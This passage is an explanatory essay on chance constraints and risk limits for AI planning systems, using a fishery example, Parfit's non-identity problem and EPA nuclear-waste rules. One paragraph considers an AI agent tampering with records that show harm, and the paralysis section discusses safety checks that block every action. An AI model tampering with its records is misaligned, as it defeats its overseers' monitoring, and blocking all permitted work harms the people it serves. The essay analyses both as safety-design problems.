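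Let τ* be the true theory, and choose a small error probability δ. If κ is less than δ times the prior weight of τ*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathbb{P}_{\tau^{*}}(\text{harm})\ \le\ \max_{\tau\in T_{\kappa}}\ \mathbb{P}_{\tau}(\text{harm})$$

holds at every moment and for every action. The proof relies on the fact that data seldom count heavily against the theory that generates them. The probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. As long as it stays above this level, the true theory remains in the set, so the highest estimate cannot be lower than the true probability.

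Suppose the fishery system is considering a larger catch under a 2 per cent limit, and four theories remain:

| Theory | Current weight | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The stock recovers quickly | 60% | 0.1% |
| The stock recovers slowly | 30% | 0.5% |
| Both bays depend on one breeding ground | 8% | 4% |
| A hidden disease is spreading | 2% | 50% |

The weighted average is 1.5 per cent, so an ordinary chance constraint permits the larger catch. With κ at 5 per cent, the system drops the disease theory and gets an upper bound of 4 per cent, which is above the limit. Lowering κ to 1 per cent keeps all four theories and raises the bound to 50 per cent. If the disease is real, only the 50 per cent bound is correct.

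Bengio and colleagues tested the check in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a certain level. High rewards were both the agent's goal and the source of danger, as large catches are in a fishery. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a 95 per cent guarantee would require κ to be below about 0.00005.

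With κ close to zero, the check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With κ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. In that range, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the simple weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In this experiment, the agent was not useful at the settings that gave a strong guarantee.

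Even a correct bound on each action's risk doesn't limit the total risk, because small risks add up over many actions. The designers must also count δ, the chance that the bound itself fails, towards the permitted probability.

The guarantee also requires the true theory to have a prior weight above zero. Nobody can write down a complete theory of a fishery, let alone of a society, so the true theory will almost certainly be missing from the list. With enough independent data, the weights then tend to concentrate on the listed theories that are closest to the truth overall. But a theory that predicts ordinary years very well can still be wrong about collapses. Bengio and colleagues hope that bounds based on partial explanations might remove the need to include the true theory, and list this as an open problem.

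Their method does help with one subtle kind of error. "Harm has occurred" and "the records show harm" make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so no data from that period can distinguish the two theories. With a small enough κ, both stay in the set. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, an agent that follows the most pessimistic theory has a reason not to tamper even once.

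### How accurate would the model of a government have to be?

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) calculate how accurate a model would have to be for an AI system to make public decisions such as setting taxes. They combine individuals' well-being into a single welfare figure for each state of society. The system tries to maximise expected future welfare, discounted by a factor γ per period. A policy is near-optimal if its expected welfare is within a chosen tolerance of the best achievable.

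Let θ be this tolerance as a share of the range from the lowest to the highest possible discounted welfare. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of what happens next and the model's, taken for the state and action where it is largest. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a computable near-optimal policy exists if

$$D<\frac{\theta^{2}(1-\gamma)^{4}}{8} .$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the right-hand side is

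$$\frac{0.1^{2}\times 0.01^{4}}{8}=1.25\times10^{-11} .$$

At this level of accuracy, the model could misstate the probability of any event in the next period by at most 2.5 in a million. The divergence is the amount by which one observation raises, on average, the log odds in favour of the true process over the model. At a divergence of 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹, it would take about 80 billion observations to raise those odds by a factor of 2.7, so a government that makes one observation a year could never confirm that its model was this good. The model would also have to be this accurate for every possible state and action, including policies that nobody has tried.

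The condition becomes even stricter when the system gives more weight to the distant future. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the permitted divergence by a factor of 10,000, and as γ approaches 1, it approaches zero. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less accurate model might still produce good decisions, but this theorem would not guarantee them. Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such policies could be a primary tool for social decisions. They also assume that the members of society and their preferences stay the same, which is hardly true over several generations.

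They therefore propose a weaker standard, called a safe policy, which only has to avoid actions that destroy society's prospects. After each permitted action, the best available policy must still achieve an expected future welfare of at least ω, averaged over the states that may follow. The system can take suggestions from any other AI, estimate the best achievable expected welfare after each suggested action, and block every action whose estimate does not exceed ω by a safety margin.

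The margin grows with the model's error. Let η now be the largest error in any one-period probability that the divergence allows. With γ at 0.99, the part of the margin due to this error is 200η times the welfare range. An η of 0.001 requires a margin of 20 per cent of the range. The corresponding divergence is about 160,000 times the limit for near-optimality, so the weaker standard is far easier to meet. But if η reaches 0.005, the margin covers the whole range and the system blocks every action.

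Because this kind of safety protects options rather than people, a policy could keep each generation hungry and still count as safe, as long as a better policy could always restore the fishery later. The requirement also averages over the states that may follow, so it can allow a small chance of ruin if the other prospects are good enough. Designers who want to protect a decent minimum would have to add a chance constraint or a CVaR limit.

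### Do robust limits end in paralysis?

Each of these remedies can leave the system unable to act. The conformal margin makes some problems unsolvable, the worst-case calculation can put the risk at 100 per cent, the committee of theories rejected nearly every action, and the safe policy halts when its model is too poor. Critics may reasonably conclude that robust limits bring back the problem with strict constraints.

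The objection is decisive against very small limits. If the model's probabilities may be wrong by 0.5 percentage points, no plan can robustly satisfy a limit of one in a million, however safe it really is. A limit of 1 per cent still works, because the system only has to find a plan with a calculated risk of at most 0.5 per cent, such as "minimal catch". A robust limit ε can separate acceptable from unacceptable plans only if it is larger than the error it allows for.

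A program that sends files can stop and wait, but halting can also carry risks, as closing a fishery does. The designers therefore have to assess the fallback with the same set of models as the other options. If every option exceeds the limit, the system can choose the one with the lowest worst-case risk, following the earlier rule of minimising the excess. The numbers below are again invented.

| Option | Calculated risk | Possible error, in percentage points | Worst-case risk |
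|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current catch | 1.5% | 0.5 | 2% |
| Close the fishery | 0.8% | 2 | 2.8% |
| Move to a new fishing ground | 0.5% | 4 | 4.5% |

Under a 1 per cent limit, no option is acceptable, so the system keeps the current catch. In doing so, it chooses the option with the highest calculated risk because people understand that option best. This is sensible if the unfamiliar options could be as bad as the worst case. Otherwise, the system will continue a slow, well-documented decline while safer alternatives go untried.

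Small, reversible trials can reduce this bias by narrowing the possible error of a new option before anyone depends on it. Bengio and colleagues suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The agent could also ask a person to approve each doubtful action, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests grow tired of checking them.

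None of this helps much with dangers that nobody has thought of, since a trial measures only what its designers know to look for. Safeguards that work whatever the cause are more useful. For example, an emergency food reserve feeds people as well after a disease that was missing from every model as it does after a collapse due to overfishing. But a system that judges plans only by their calculated risks will undervalue the reserve, because its model leaves out some of the disasters in which people would need it.

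## What counts as a violation when the people at risk do not yet exist?

So far, a violation in the fishery has meant that a later generation falls below a decent minimum. People who do not yet exist would get almost no protection under a more familiar standard that designers might prefer, on which a violation happens when a policy makes somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been. This is close to what people usually mean by harm.

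### Parfit's risky policy

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a community choosing between two energy policies. Both are safe for at least three centuries. The risky one raises living standards a little over the next century, but leaves nuclear waste buried where an earthquake could eventually release it. The community chooses the risky policy, and many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation that gives people born afterwards an incurable disease. The disease has no effects until it kills them at about 40. Thousands die this way, although their lives are worth living.

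Most people feel that the community has wronged the victims, but the risky policy did not make them worse off, because they would never have existed under the safe one. This is the non-identity problem. An energy policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later would be a different child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, for example, a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births since 1987. After several centuries, probably everyone alive owes their existence to the choice of energy policy.

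The legal scholar Crespi gives a cruder example, in which a government seals all its high-level radioactive waste in steel barrels that last perhaps 200 years, drops them into the Pacific and spends the billions it saves on urgent social needs. Crespi expects most people to see this as an egregious violation of duties to distant generations, but here too it is hard to name anyone the policy would make worse off.

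Catch limits also affect where people work and when they have children. Let w_i be the well-being of person i, and compare a policy π with some baseline policy π₀. On the familiar standard, a violation happens if

$$w_i(\pi)<w_i(\pi_0)\quad\text{for some person } i \text{ who exists under both policies.}$$

The two possible populations diverge over time until nobody would exist under both. The probability of a violation among people born after that point is zero, however badly they live. But almost any change in the catch limits will make some fisher alive today worse off, so the probability of a violation among existing people is close to 100 per cent. A 2 per cent limit would therefore forbid nearly every change for the sake of people alive now, without protecting distant generations. Comparing people with their own earlier condition does not help, because people who do not yet exist have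 no earlier condition.

### Rights and minimum standards

Designers could instead count a policy as a violation if it infringes a right of somebody who will exist. Some philosophers object that people who do not exist cannot have rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, future people don't need to have rights now. People born in 2150 will have rights then, based on their interests then, and decisions made today can damage those interests. This argument doesn't require anyone to know who these people will be, or to accept that anybody has a right to be born, but it does need a theory of rights that includes them, such as the "interest theory", on which a right only has to protect an interest. The "will theory" excludes people who will live long after the duty-bearers have died, because it holds that only someone who can enforce or waive a right can have it.

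The non-identity problem also raises the possibility that victims would waive their rights. Parfit considers a child with a life-shortening condition whose mother could have waited and had a different, healthier child. He writes that in the child's place, he would not regret his mother's choice and would waive any right it had infringed. The earthquake victims might say the same. But people can have a legitimate complaint about a decision without wishing it had gone the other way, so their gladness to be alive does not settle whether the community wronged them.

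Rights are also awkward to put into a chance constraint. In a town of 10,000 people, somebody will almost certainly go hungry in the next two centuries whatever the system does. If every case counted, the probability of a violation would be close to 100 per cent, so the designers would have to decide which cases the system is responsible for.

The third definition, which the fishery's designers have used all along, counts a violation whenever a later generation lives below a decent minimum, whoever its members are. Meyer and Roser (2009), in *Enough for the Future*, defend a threshold conception of harm as an answer to the non-identity problem, and set the threshold at having enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an agent harms a person only if three conditions hold:

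1. The agent causes or allows the person to be below the threshold.
2. The person would not be in that state if the agent had not acted towards them at all.
3. If some harm was unavoidable, the agent failed to keep it as small as possible.

The earthquake victims satisfy the second condition because people who never exist are not in a bad state. The fishery's definition is simpler because it counts every shortfall, whatever its cause.

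This definition avoids the non-identity problem, but it ignores losses that leave people above the minimum. By this standard, a thief who steals a rich man's car does not harm him, because the man still has more than enough. The fishery system could likewise hold every later generation at 101 per cent of the minimum without violating the constraint, even if a little restraint now would give them three times as much.

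The definition of a violation also depends heavily on what the minimum measures. Parfit's victims may have plenty of food and money until they die, so a minimum set in those terms would not be violated unless it also included length of life. A minimum based on satisfaction could be met because people had learned to expect less. Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, points out that people get used to a degraded environment. If migratory birds stopped crossing north-western Europe, later inhabitants might never know what they were missing. Basic needs such as food and health do not adapt in this way.

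Designers could combine two definitions and count a violation if people fall below the minimum or if a policy makes them worse off. Parfit's example of two medical programmes shows a drawback. One programme treats fetuses for a condition that would leave the child with a disability. The other advises women to postpone conception until a treatment has removed the condition, so that a different, healthy child is born. The programmes would prevent the same number of disabilities, but there is money for only one. Parfit thinks it makes no moral difference which one loses its funding. If the disability is severe enough to put a child below the minimum, cancelling the first programme violates both parts of the combined definition, while cancelling the second violates only the minimum. People who already exist would then arguably have a stronger claim than people whose existence is not yet settled.

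### How extinction can satisfy the limit

A plan can avoid any risk that a later generation lives below the minimum by ensuring that there are no later generations. Suppose that humanity continues under one plan, which has a 5 per cent probability of a violation. Under another plan, people stop having children, and the probability is zero. A 2 per cent limit permits only the second plan. The good lives that the first plan would bring do not count in its favour, because the constraint excludes it before the system compares benefits. A fishery system could do the same on a small scale by encouraging every family to leave the coast, so that nobody is left there to go hungry.

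A joint limit penalises long futures even when nobody proposes extinction. Because independent risks add up, a 2 per cent limit allows two more generations that each face a 1 per cent risk, but not a third. Each additional generation counts against a plan, even though it would have a 99 per cent chance of living well.

The loophole comes from the view, which many people find attractive, that only those who exist at some time count morally. This view fits the common belief that couples have no duty to create a happy child but do have a duty not to create a miserable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the question of what follows when nobody knows beforehand whether a life will be good or bad. If good lives count for nothing and bad lives count against, the risk of a bad life counts against having a child, and the chance of a good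 life does nothing to offset it.

One repair adds a separate limit on extinction:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(\text{no later generation})\le\varepsilon_E .$$

The extinction limit presupposes only that the end of humanity would be bad for some reason. Somebody who thinks that unborn people lose nothing can still accept it, perhaps because people alive now want their projects and traditions to continue. But if the limit is 1 per cent, the first plan is still impermissible, and so is the second. The system would then have to fall back on the earlier rule of minimising the excess. It would continue humanity, which exceeds the limit by 3 percentage points, rather than end it, which exceeds the limit by 99. The limit also doesn't specify how many people must survive, so a thousand survivors would satisfy it.

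The other repair treats non-existence as a loss, so a generation that never lives counts as a violation, just like a generation below the minimum. This assumes an impersonal view, on which the world is worse without good lives it could have contained, even though nobody suffers from their absence. The best-known version is the total view, which adds up the well-being in all lives. Parfit showed that on this view a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, an implication he called the repugnant conclusion.

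### Counting losses in a changing population

Tail-risk measures have the same problem. A CVaR limit needs a defined loss, so the designers have to decide whether to use the number of people below the minimum or their share of the population. The table compares four invented plans using the CVaR over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. The last column also counts each person who is missing from a possible population of 10 million.

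| Plan | Later people | People below the minimum | CVaR, number | CVaR, share | CVaR, number including missing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 10 million |
| Small | 1 million | 50,000 with probability 5%, otherwise 0 | 50,000 | 5% | 9.05 million |
| Large | 10 million | 200,000 with probability 5%, otherwise 0 | 200,000 | 2% | 200,000 |
| Crowded | 10 million | 8 million for certain | 8 million | 80% | 8 million |

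"Small" and "large" have the same probability of a violation. Counting the people below the minimum favours "small" over "large", although each person under "small" has a 0.25 per cent chance of falling below the minimum, compared with 0.1 per cent under "large". Total loss penalises a large population for its size, and "ending" has the best score.

The share favours "large", but it can hide harm to small groups. The 200,000 people might be the entire population of an island chain. If another 10 million people lived comfortably elsewhere, the CVaR would fall from 2 to 1 per cent even though nobody on the islands had more to eat. Separate limits for each community would help, but somebody would have to draw the boundaries between communities. For "ending", the share is zero divided by zero, so the designers need an extra rule for extinction anyway.

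Counting missing people makes "large" the best plan and "ending" the worst. But "crowded" now beats "small", even though 80 per cent of the people in "crowded" live below the minimum. The result also depends on the reference population. If the designers decided that 100 million people could live, even "large" would score 90.2 million.

They could give each missing person a smaller weight w, with a person below the minimum counting as 1. In this example, any w between 0.05 and about 0.88 ranks "small" ahead of both "ending" and "crowded". If the system compares expected losses, a person with probability p of living below the minimum adds p to the expected loss if they are born, and w if they are not. The system therefore prefers that the person exist only when p is less than w. When w is zero, it accepts no risk of a life below the minimum, and when w is 1, it accepts any risk short of certainty.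 Any w above zero also gives the system a reason to encourage births until the population reaches the reference size, which many people would find intrusive.

Designers also need to decide whether deeper shortfalls should count for more. Suppose there is enough food either to lift ten people from 95 per cent of the minimum to the full minimum, or to lift one person from 20 to 60 per cent. Counting the people below the minimum favours helping the ten, and so does adding up the shortfalls, since the first option removes 50 percentage points and the second only 40. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds both rules problematic because they often sacrifice the worst off, and discusses giving extra weight to people further below the minimum. If the designers square each shortfall, for example, the first option reduces the loss by 250 and the second by 4,800. This weighting protects the worst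 off but does not settle how many people there should be.

Theorists often avoid these choices by assuming a fixed population, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer did for their AI government. The economist John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism from expected utility theory, impartiality and the principle that an option is preferable if it gives each person better prospects. His theorem applies only when the same people exist whatever the planner does. Others have since extended his approach to changing populations, some using utilitarian assumptions and some using person-affecting ones.

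### Would the usual justifications for risk still work?

Drivers, factories and airlines put other people at risk every day. People usually justify imposing such risks on their contemporaries by pointing to consent, compensation, a fair share of the benefits or the low risk to each person.

Consent is the least promising criterion for future people, because nobody can ask them. Doorn mentions proposals to reserve parliamentary seats for their representatives or to create independent offices for future generations. But people in these posts would start from today's values, which may change. Guessing whether future people would consent once they exist sets too low a standard, since anyone glad to be alive might approve of whatever policy led to their birth. Kermisch (2015) distinguishes close generations, who will still remember where nuclear waste lies, from remote generations, who will not.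 Close generations can at least decide whether to go on living with the risk, whereas remote ones may not know it exists.

Compensation normally restores victims to the position they would otherwise have been in, but the earthquake victims would not otherwise have existed. A fund or a food reserve could still bring people up to the minimum. Doorn also discusses Brian Barry's proposal that a generation using up natural resources should leave enough technology and capital to make up for the lost productive opportunities. This proposal avoids the non-identity problem because it compares the opportunities open to whoever lives later. But money cannot replace some losses, such as homes and ecosystems, and Doorn considers it unjust to pass on risks simply because later generations may have better technology.

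Even a measure meant to protect future people can cause them irreversible losses. Doorn's example is a proposal to close off the North Sea with two huge dams, which would turn it into a freshwater lake and protect more than 25 million people from rising seas. The dams would also rule out most other ways of adapting. She therefore suggests two limits for such projects, a lower one to ensure enough protection from the original danger and an upper one to exclude new risks of irreversible damage.

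A fair share of the benefits can justify exposing people to the risks of road traffic, since even those who do not drive rely on ambulances and deliveries. In the fishery, people alive now eat the fish while later generations bear much of the risk. Nuclear power similarly provides electricity now and leaves waste for thousands of years. The justification works better if the fishery's income pays for schools, ports or knowledge that later people will use. Designers would have to check that these benefits reach the people at risk and would still help them if the fish stock collapsed.

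Ordinary statements about risk do not depend on a particular person's identity, so they can apply to people who do not yet exist. When an insurer calculates a driver's risk, it calculates the risk for drivers of a certain age in a certain area. Designers can likewise estimate the risk for anyone who will live on this coast in 2200. The non-identity problem therefore does not rule out a justification based on low risk to each person. But, as before, a low risk to each generation is compatible with the certainty that one of them will be ruined.

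### When is the risk itself a wrong?

Lukas Meyer, Fabian Schuppert, Harald Stelzer and Adriana Placani develop a rights-based account in a chapter of *Towards the Ethics of a Green Future*, edited by Düwell, Bos and van Steenbergen. They reject a general right not to be put at risk because it would be too strict. For example, a highly qualified job applicant increases every other applicant's risk of failure but does not infringe their rights. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, agrees that an unqualified right would drastically restrict people's freedom, but adds that a rights-based ethics cannot treat risks to others as insignificant.

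Meyer and Stelzer argue in *Risk-Averse Sufficientarianism* (2018) that people alive now impose risks of rights violations on future people, though they do not necessarily harm them. Imposing such a risk may be wrong even if no harm results. In the chapter's example, someone points a gun at another person and pulls the trigger without knowing whether it is loaded. It isn't, but the act still seems wrong. If this is right, the permitted probability ε is the level of risk above which a plan wrongs future people, not a limit on how often wrongs may occur. Under a 2 per cent limit, a plan with a 5 per cent risk would wrong later generations even if they all went on to live well.

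Meyer and his co-authors argue that whether a risk is acceptable depends on how important the threatened rights are, how many people could lose them, how likely this is, how the harm would be distributed and what alternatives exist. A risky act can also be justified because it protects people from something worse. The main objection is that these criteria do not yield a threshold, and the authors concede that setting one is difficult. A fixed threshold fails when every option exceeds it, while a flexible one lets people present whatever serves their interests as the lesser evil.

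Stelzer (2018), in *Climate Change Induced Risk Imposition*, considers the hard case of putting particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. The particles could protect later generations from heat, but temperatures could rise abruptly if one of those generations stopped adding them. Stelzer finds a risk-averse version of the sufficiency view promising here but acknowledges that it creates new problems.

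Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon explain the wrong differently, holding that people must act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Since nobody knows in advance whom a principle will affect, the theory considers objections from typical positions, such as living near a waste site. An objection carries less weight if the harm is unlikely. Even so, people in the further future have a strong reason to reject a principle that lets others risk their early death for slightly higher living standards, while people alive now have only a weak reason to insist on that principle. The risky policy therefore wrongs later people even if the earthquake never comes, much as a reckless driver wrongs a child he narrowly misses. Those who owe their existence to the policy cannot wholly regret it, but they can still blame the people who chose it.

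On this account, duties to later generations have the same standing as duties among contemporaries. If people had only an impersonal duty to make the future go well, those alive now could argue that their duties to one another come first.

Critics object that the complaint belongs to a position rather than a person, since no actual victim could have had a longer life. Contractualists can reply that a driver, too, owes care to whoever is on the road. This reply is less useful in the case of extinction, because if a plan ends humanity, nobody will ever occupy the later position, and it is unclear who could reject the plan on behalf of the missing generations. A contractualist designer would probably still need the separate limit on extinction.

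In *Duties to Future Generations, Proxy Consent, Intra- and Intergenerational Equity*, Shrader-Frechette (2000) criticises debates about nuclear waste for focusing on total welfare and ignoring rights. She also thinks they exaggerate the conflict between present and future people because they overlook both the measures that would ease it and the conditions for proxy consent, in which one person consents on behalf of another. In medicine, for example, parents can accept a risky treatment for a young child, provided it is for the child's own good.

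The obvious objection is that people alive now have a conflict of interest. Parents who enrolled their child in a dangerous drug trial for a fee would lose their authority to decide, and a generation that consents to a risk in return for cheap electricity or more fish is in a similar position. An independent proxy could avoid this conflict but not the non-identity problem. A sick child exists whatever the parents decide, but a long-term policy affects which people will exist, and therefore whom the proxy represents. If the proxy represents the particular people a plan would bring into existence, almost any plan that gives them lives worth living is in their interest. To refuse the risky policy, the proxy would have to represent whoever lives later and insist on what any of them would need.

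## What probability of harm to future people could be acceptable?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to answer this question with actual numbers. Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and in 1985 the agency issued a rule on how much of it may escape from an underground repository. The rule is a chance constraint over 10,000 years with two tiers of severity. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *40 CFR § 191.13* (2013), designers must provide a "reasonable expectation" that the total release of radioactive material over that period has

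- less than 1 chance in 10 of exceeding a set quantity, and
- less than 1 chance in 1,000 of exceeding ten times that quantity.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements* still had the same wording in February 2026.

EPA worked out the quantity from a number of deaths. It explained in the Federal Register (1985) that releases at the limit, from the waste of 100,000 tonnes of reactor fuel, would cause about 1,000 premature cancer deaths over 10,000 years, or one every ten years. If D is the number of deaths from a repository of this size, the rule amounts to

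$$\mathbb{P}(D>1{,}000)<\frac{1}{10} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}(D>10{,}000)<\frac{1}{1{,}000} .$$

EPA sums this up as no more than 1,000 deaths, but the rule allows more. Suppose a repository has a probability of just over 90 per cent of causing 1,000 deaths, just under 9.9 per cent of causing 10,000, and just under 0.1 per cent of causing more than 10,000. It would satisfy both conditions, but the first two outcomes alone would bring its expected number of deaths to about 900 + 990 = 1,890. The rule does not limit the number of deaths in the worst outcome. EPA expected real repositories to do much better. Its models predicted between about ten and a little over a hundred deaths, though it warned that such figures are speculative and mainly useful for comparing risks.

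A separate requirement protects individuals. For 10,000 years, a repository undisturbed by human intrusion or unlikely natural events may not expose any member of the public to more than 15 millirems of radiation a year. Using a common estimate that each sievert (100,000 millirems) carries a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer, each year of exposure at that limit adds a risk of about 1 in 130,000. The 1985 version allowed 25 millirems a year to the whole body and covered only the first 1,000 years.

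### One in a billion and one in ten

Limits come in different units, so their numbers are hard to compare. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from several industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. That number is 100 million times smaller than the waste rule's 1 chance in 10, but the risk accumulates with each hour. An AI system held to the same hourly limit and run without a break for 200 years, or about 1.75 million hours, could have a total risk of up to 0.18 per cent. That is almost the risk of "minimal catch", the safest policy in the first fishery example. Over 10,000 years the total could reach 8.4 per cent, close to the waste rule's limit.

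The table converts several limits to the same two periods, assuming that the risk is constant and independent from year to year.

| Limit | As stated | Over 200 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation: failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 0.18% | 8.4% |
| UK nuclear plants: death of a member of the public, unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 2.0% | 63% |
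| UK nuclear plants: the same harm, broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million per plant-year | 0.02% | 1.0% |
| US nuclear waste: release above the set quantity | 1 in 10 over 10,000 years | 0.21% | 10% |
| US nuclear waste: release above ten times the quantity | 1 in 1,000 over 10,000 years | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| Swiss installations and tunnels: 1,000 deaths, unacceptable above | 1 in a billion per year | 0.00002% | 0.001% |

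The conversion is rough for nuclear waste, because releases add up over the whole period and would probably come late, after the barriers have decayed. The aviation figures describe one machine in constant use. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year (a round number for illustration), the same limit permits a catastrophic failure every 20 years, or about ten in two centuries. A limit per flight-hour lets the total grow as more people fly.

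A limit can also look looser only because it covers more hazards. The US regulator of rocket launches used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. It replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the earlier total of 90.

Climate policy has the most permissive figures. Neubersch and colleagues used a 66 per cent chance of staying below 2 °C, following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 per cent. The panel uses that scale so that readers can compare scientists' statements of confidence. A planner who adopts the figure as a target accepts a 34 per cent probability of failure and turns a definition of a word into a moral limit. Other climate studies described earlier used permitted probabilities between 5 and 50 per cent.

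It doesn't follow that climate planners care less about later generations than nuclear regulators do. Warming can miss the target by a tenth of a degree, and the damage then differs little from the damage at 2 °C, whereas an aircraft that cannot land usually kills everyone on board. Any permitted probability belongs to a particular harm, and several regulators make the link explicit. The Dutch nuclear standard permits an accident with 10 × N deaths a yearly probability of

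$$\frac{10^{-5}}{N^{2}} .$$

One standard allows a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, 1 in 10 million for a hundred deaths, and 1 in a billion for a thousand. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times less likely. The two tiers of the US waste rule use the same ratio. Both standards are thus stricter about large disasters than a limit on expected deaths would be.

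### Copying a number, or borrowing one from nature

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues find that many set the limit for an individual's death at 1 in a million per year. Limits vary far more for large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, so designers can find precedents for widely different limits.

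Regulators who set a risk limit by precedent assume that the two activities offer similar benefits to the people at risk. Some refer to the risks people accept when driving, but drivers benefit from the trip. Maritime regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute, such as scientific discoveries. The method has a worse problem for future people, because revenue measures what customers pay today for benefits they receive themselves.

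For comparison, EPA estimated that the uranium would have caused between 10 and 100,000 deaths over 10,000 years if nobody had mined it, depending on the assumptions. The Federal Register describes the limit of 1,000 deaths as no more than the midpoint of this range. That is correct if the midpoint is the geometric mean, which is 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 50,000, so a limit set there would allow about fifty times as many deaths.

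A background-risk standard can allow a policy to shift risk from some people to others, because it compares only total risk. Mining and burying uranium, for example, reduces the risk to people who would have lived near the ore and increases it for those who live above the repository, who are mostly different people. The standard is attractive because later generations seem to lose nothing if a policy replaces one danger with another of the same size.

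EPA also wanted a limit that the industry could meet with little extra effort, and its models suggested that the industry could. It denied that the rule set a precedent for "acceptable risk" to future generations, and insisted that no single consideration had decided the limit. The rule's history supports this last claim. The Code of Federal Regulations' *NRC and EPA Requirements for Postclosure Repository Performance* preserves an earlier draft, which used chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The final rule made both ten times larger but kept the target of 1,000 deaths, so that target cannot have determined the probabilities by itself.

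### The price hidden in a limit

Cost-benefit analysis derives a limit by comparing what each reduction in risk costs with what it is worth. Even designers who reject the method reveal a price when they choose a limit. In the earlier example with three generations, caution at a low stock, first in the second generation and then also in the third, cut the risk of collapse from 5.4 to 2.8 per cent and then to zero. The expected total fell from 8.94 to 8.80 and then to 8.52. The cost per collapse avoided is

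$$\frac{8.94-8.80}{0.054-0.028}\approx 5.4 \qquad\text{for the first step, and}\qquad \frac{8.80-8.52}{0.028}=10 \qquad\text{for the second.}$$

The first step requires giving up 0.14 in total, or about 0.05 per percentage point of risk removed, and the second requires giving up 0.10 per percentage point. Designers who set a 5 per cent limit and rule out lotteries will choose the policy with a 2.8 per cent risk. This choice implies that they would give up 5.4 to prevent a collapse, but not 10.

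Whether this is enough depends on how many generations come afterwards. A generation that fishes boldly receives 3. If a collapse is permanent and four later generations would each have received 3, the collapse destroys 12, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify giving up 10 to prevent it. The chance constraint is then more lenient towards the present generation than the method it was supposed to restrain. With only one later generation, the loss is 3, and cost-benefit analysis would not justify even the first step.

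Discounting future harm changes the answer again. If harm loses 3 per cent of its weight each year and a generation lasts 25 years, the losses of all later generations, valued from the time of the third, total only about 2.6, even if the generations never end. No number of future people could then justify giving up 5.4 to prevent a collapse. Two economists with the same model of the fishery can therefore recommend opposite policies because they discount differently.

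British safety law instead requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Regulators usually combine this with two fixed thresholds. An activity whose risk is above the higher threshold is unacceptable whatever its benefits, while a risk below the lower one needs no further reduction. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

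Suppose that a single later generation would lose 3 in a collapse, and that a sacrifice is "grossly disproportionate" if it is more than three times the benefit. The first step in the example gives up 0.14 to prevent an expected loss of 0.026 × 3 = 0.078. That is 1.8 times the benefit, so the system has to take this step, even though it fails a cost-benefit test. The second step gives up 3.3 times its benefit, so the system may stop at a risk of 2.8 per cent.

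This fixes a weakness of the plain chance constraint, which gives no reason to reduce a risk further once it is within the limit. Critics complain that the standard is vague, leads to harmful caution and stifles innovation. The fishery also has a conflict of interest, because the people who would pay a cost decide whether it is grossly disproportionate.

### Fairness and the limit of 10⁻²⁰

One starting point is the fairness principle that nobody born later should face a greater risk than people alive now accept for themselves. Applying it requires no estimate of costs. EPA's individual dose limit has this form, since it protects somebody born 9,000 years after disposal as much as somebody born the next day. The limit applies to whoever lives near the disposal site, so the non-identity problem does not weaken it. The principle's drawback is that a generation that is reckless with its own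 safety could impose equally high risks on its successors.

Other principles of fairness lead to much smaller numbers. In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn (2009) derives a numerical limit on the acceptable risk of extinction from each of three obligations, which he calls the fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options criteria. As the names suggest, they concern treating later generations fairly, letting humanity complete what it has begun, and keeping choices open for those who come later. Every limit is at or below 10⁻²⁰, or one in 100 billion billion.

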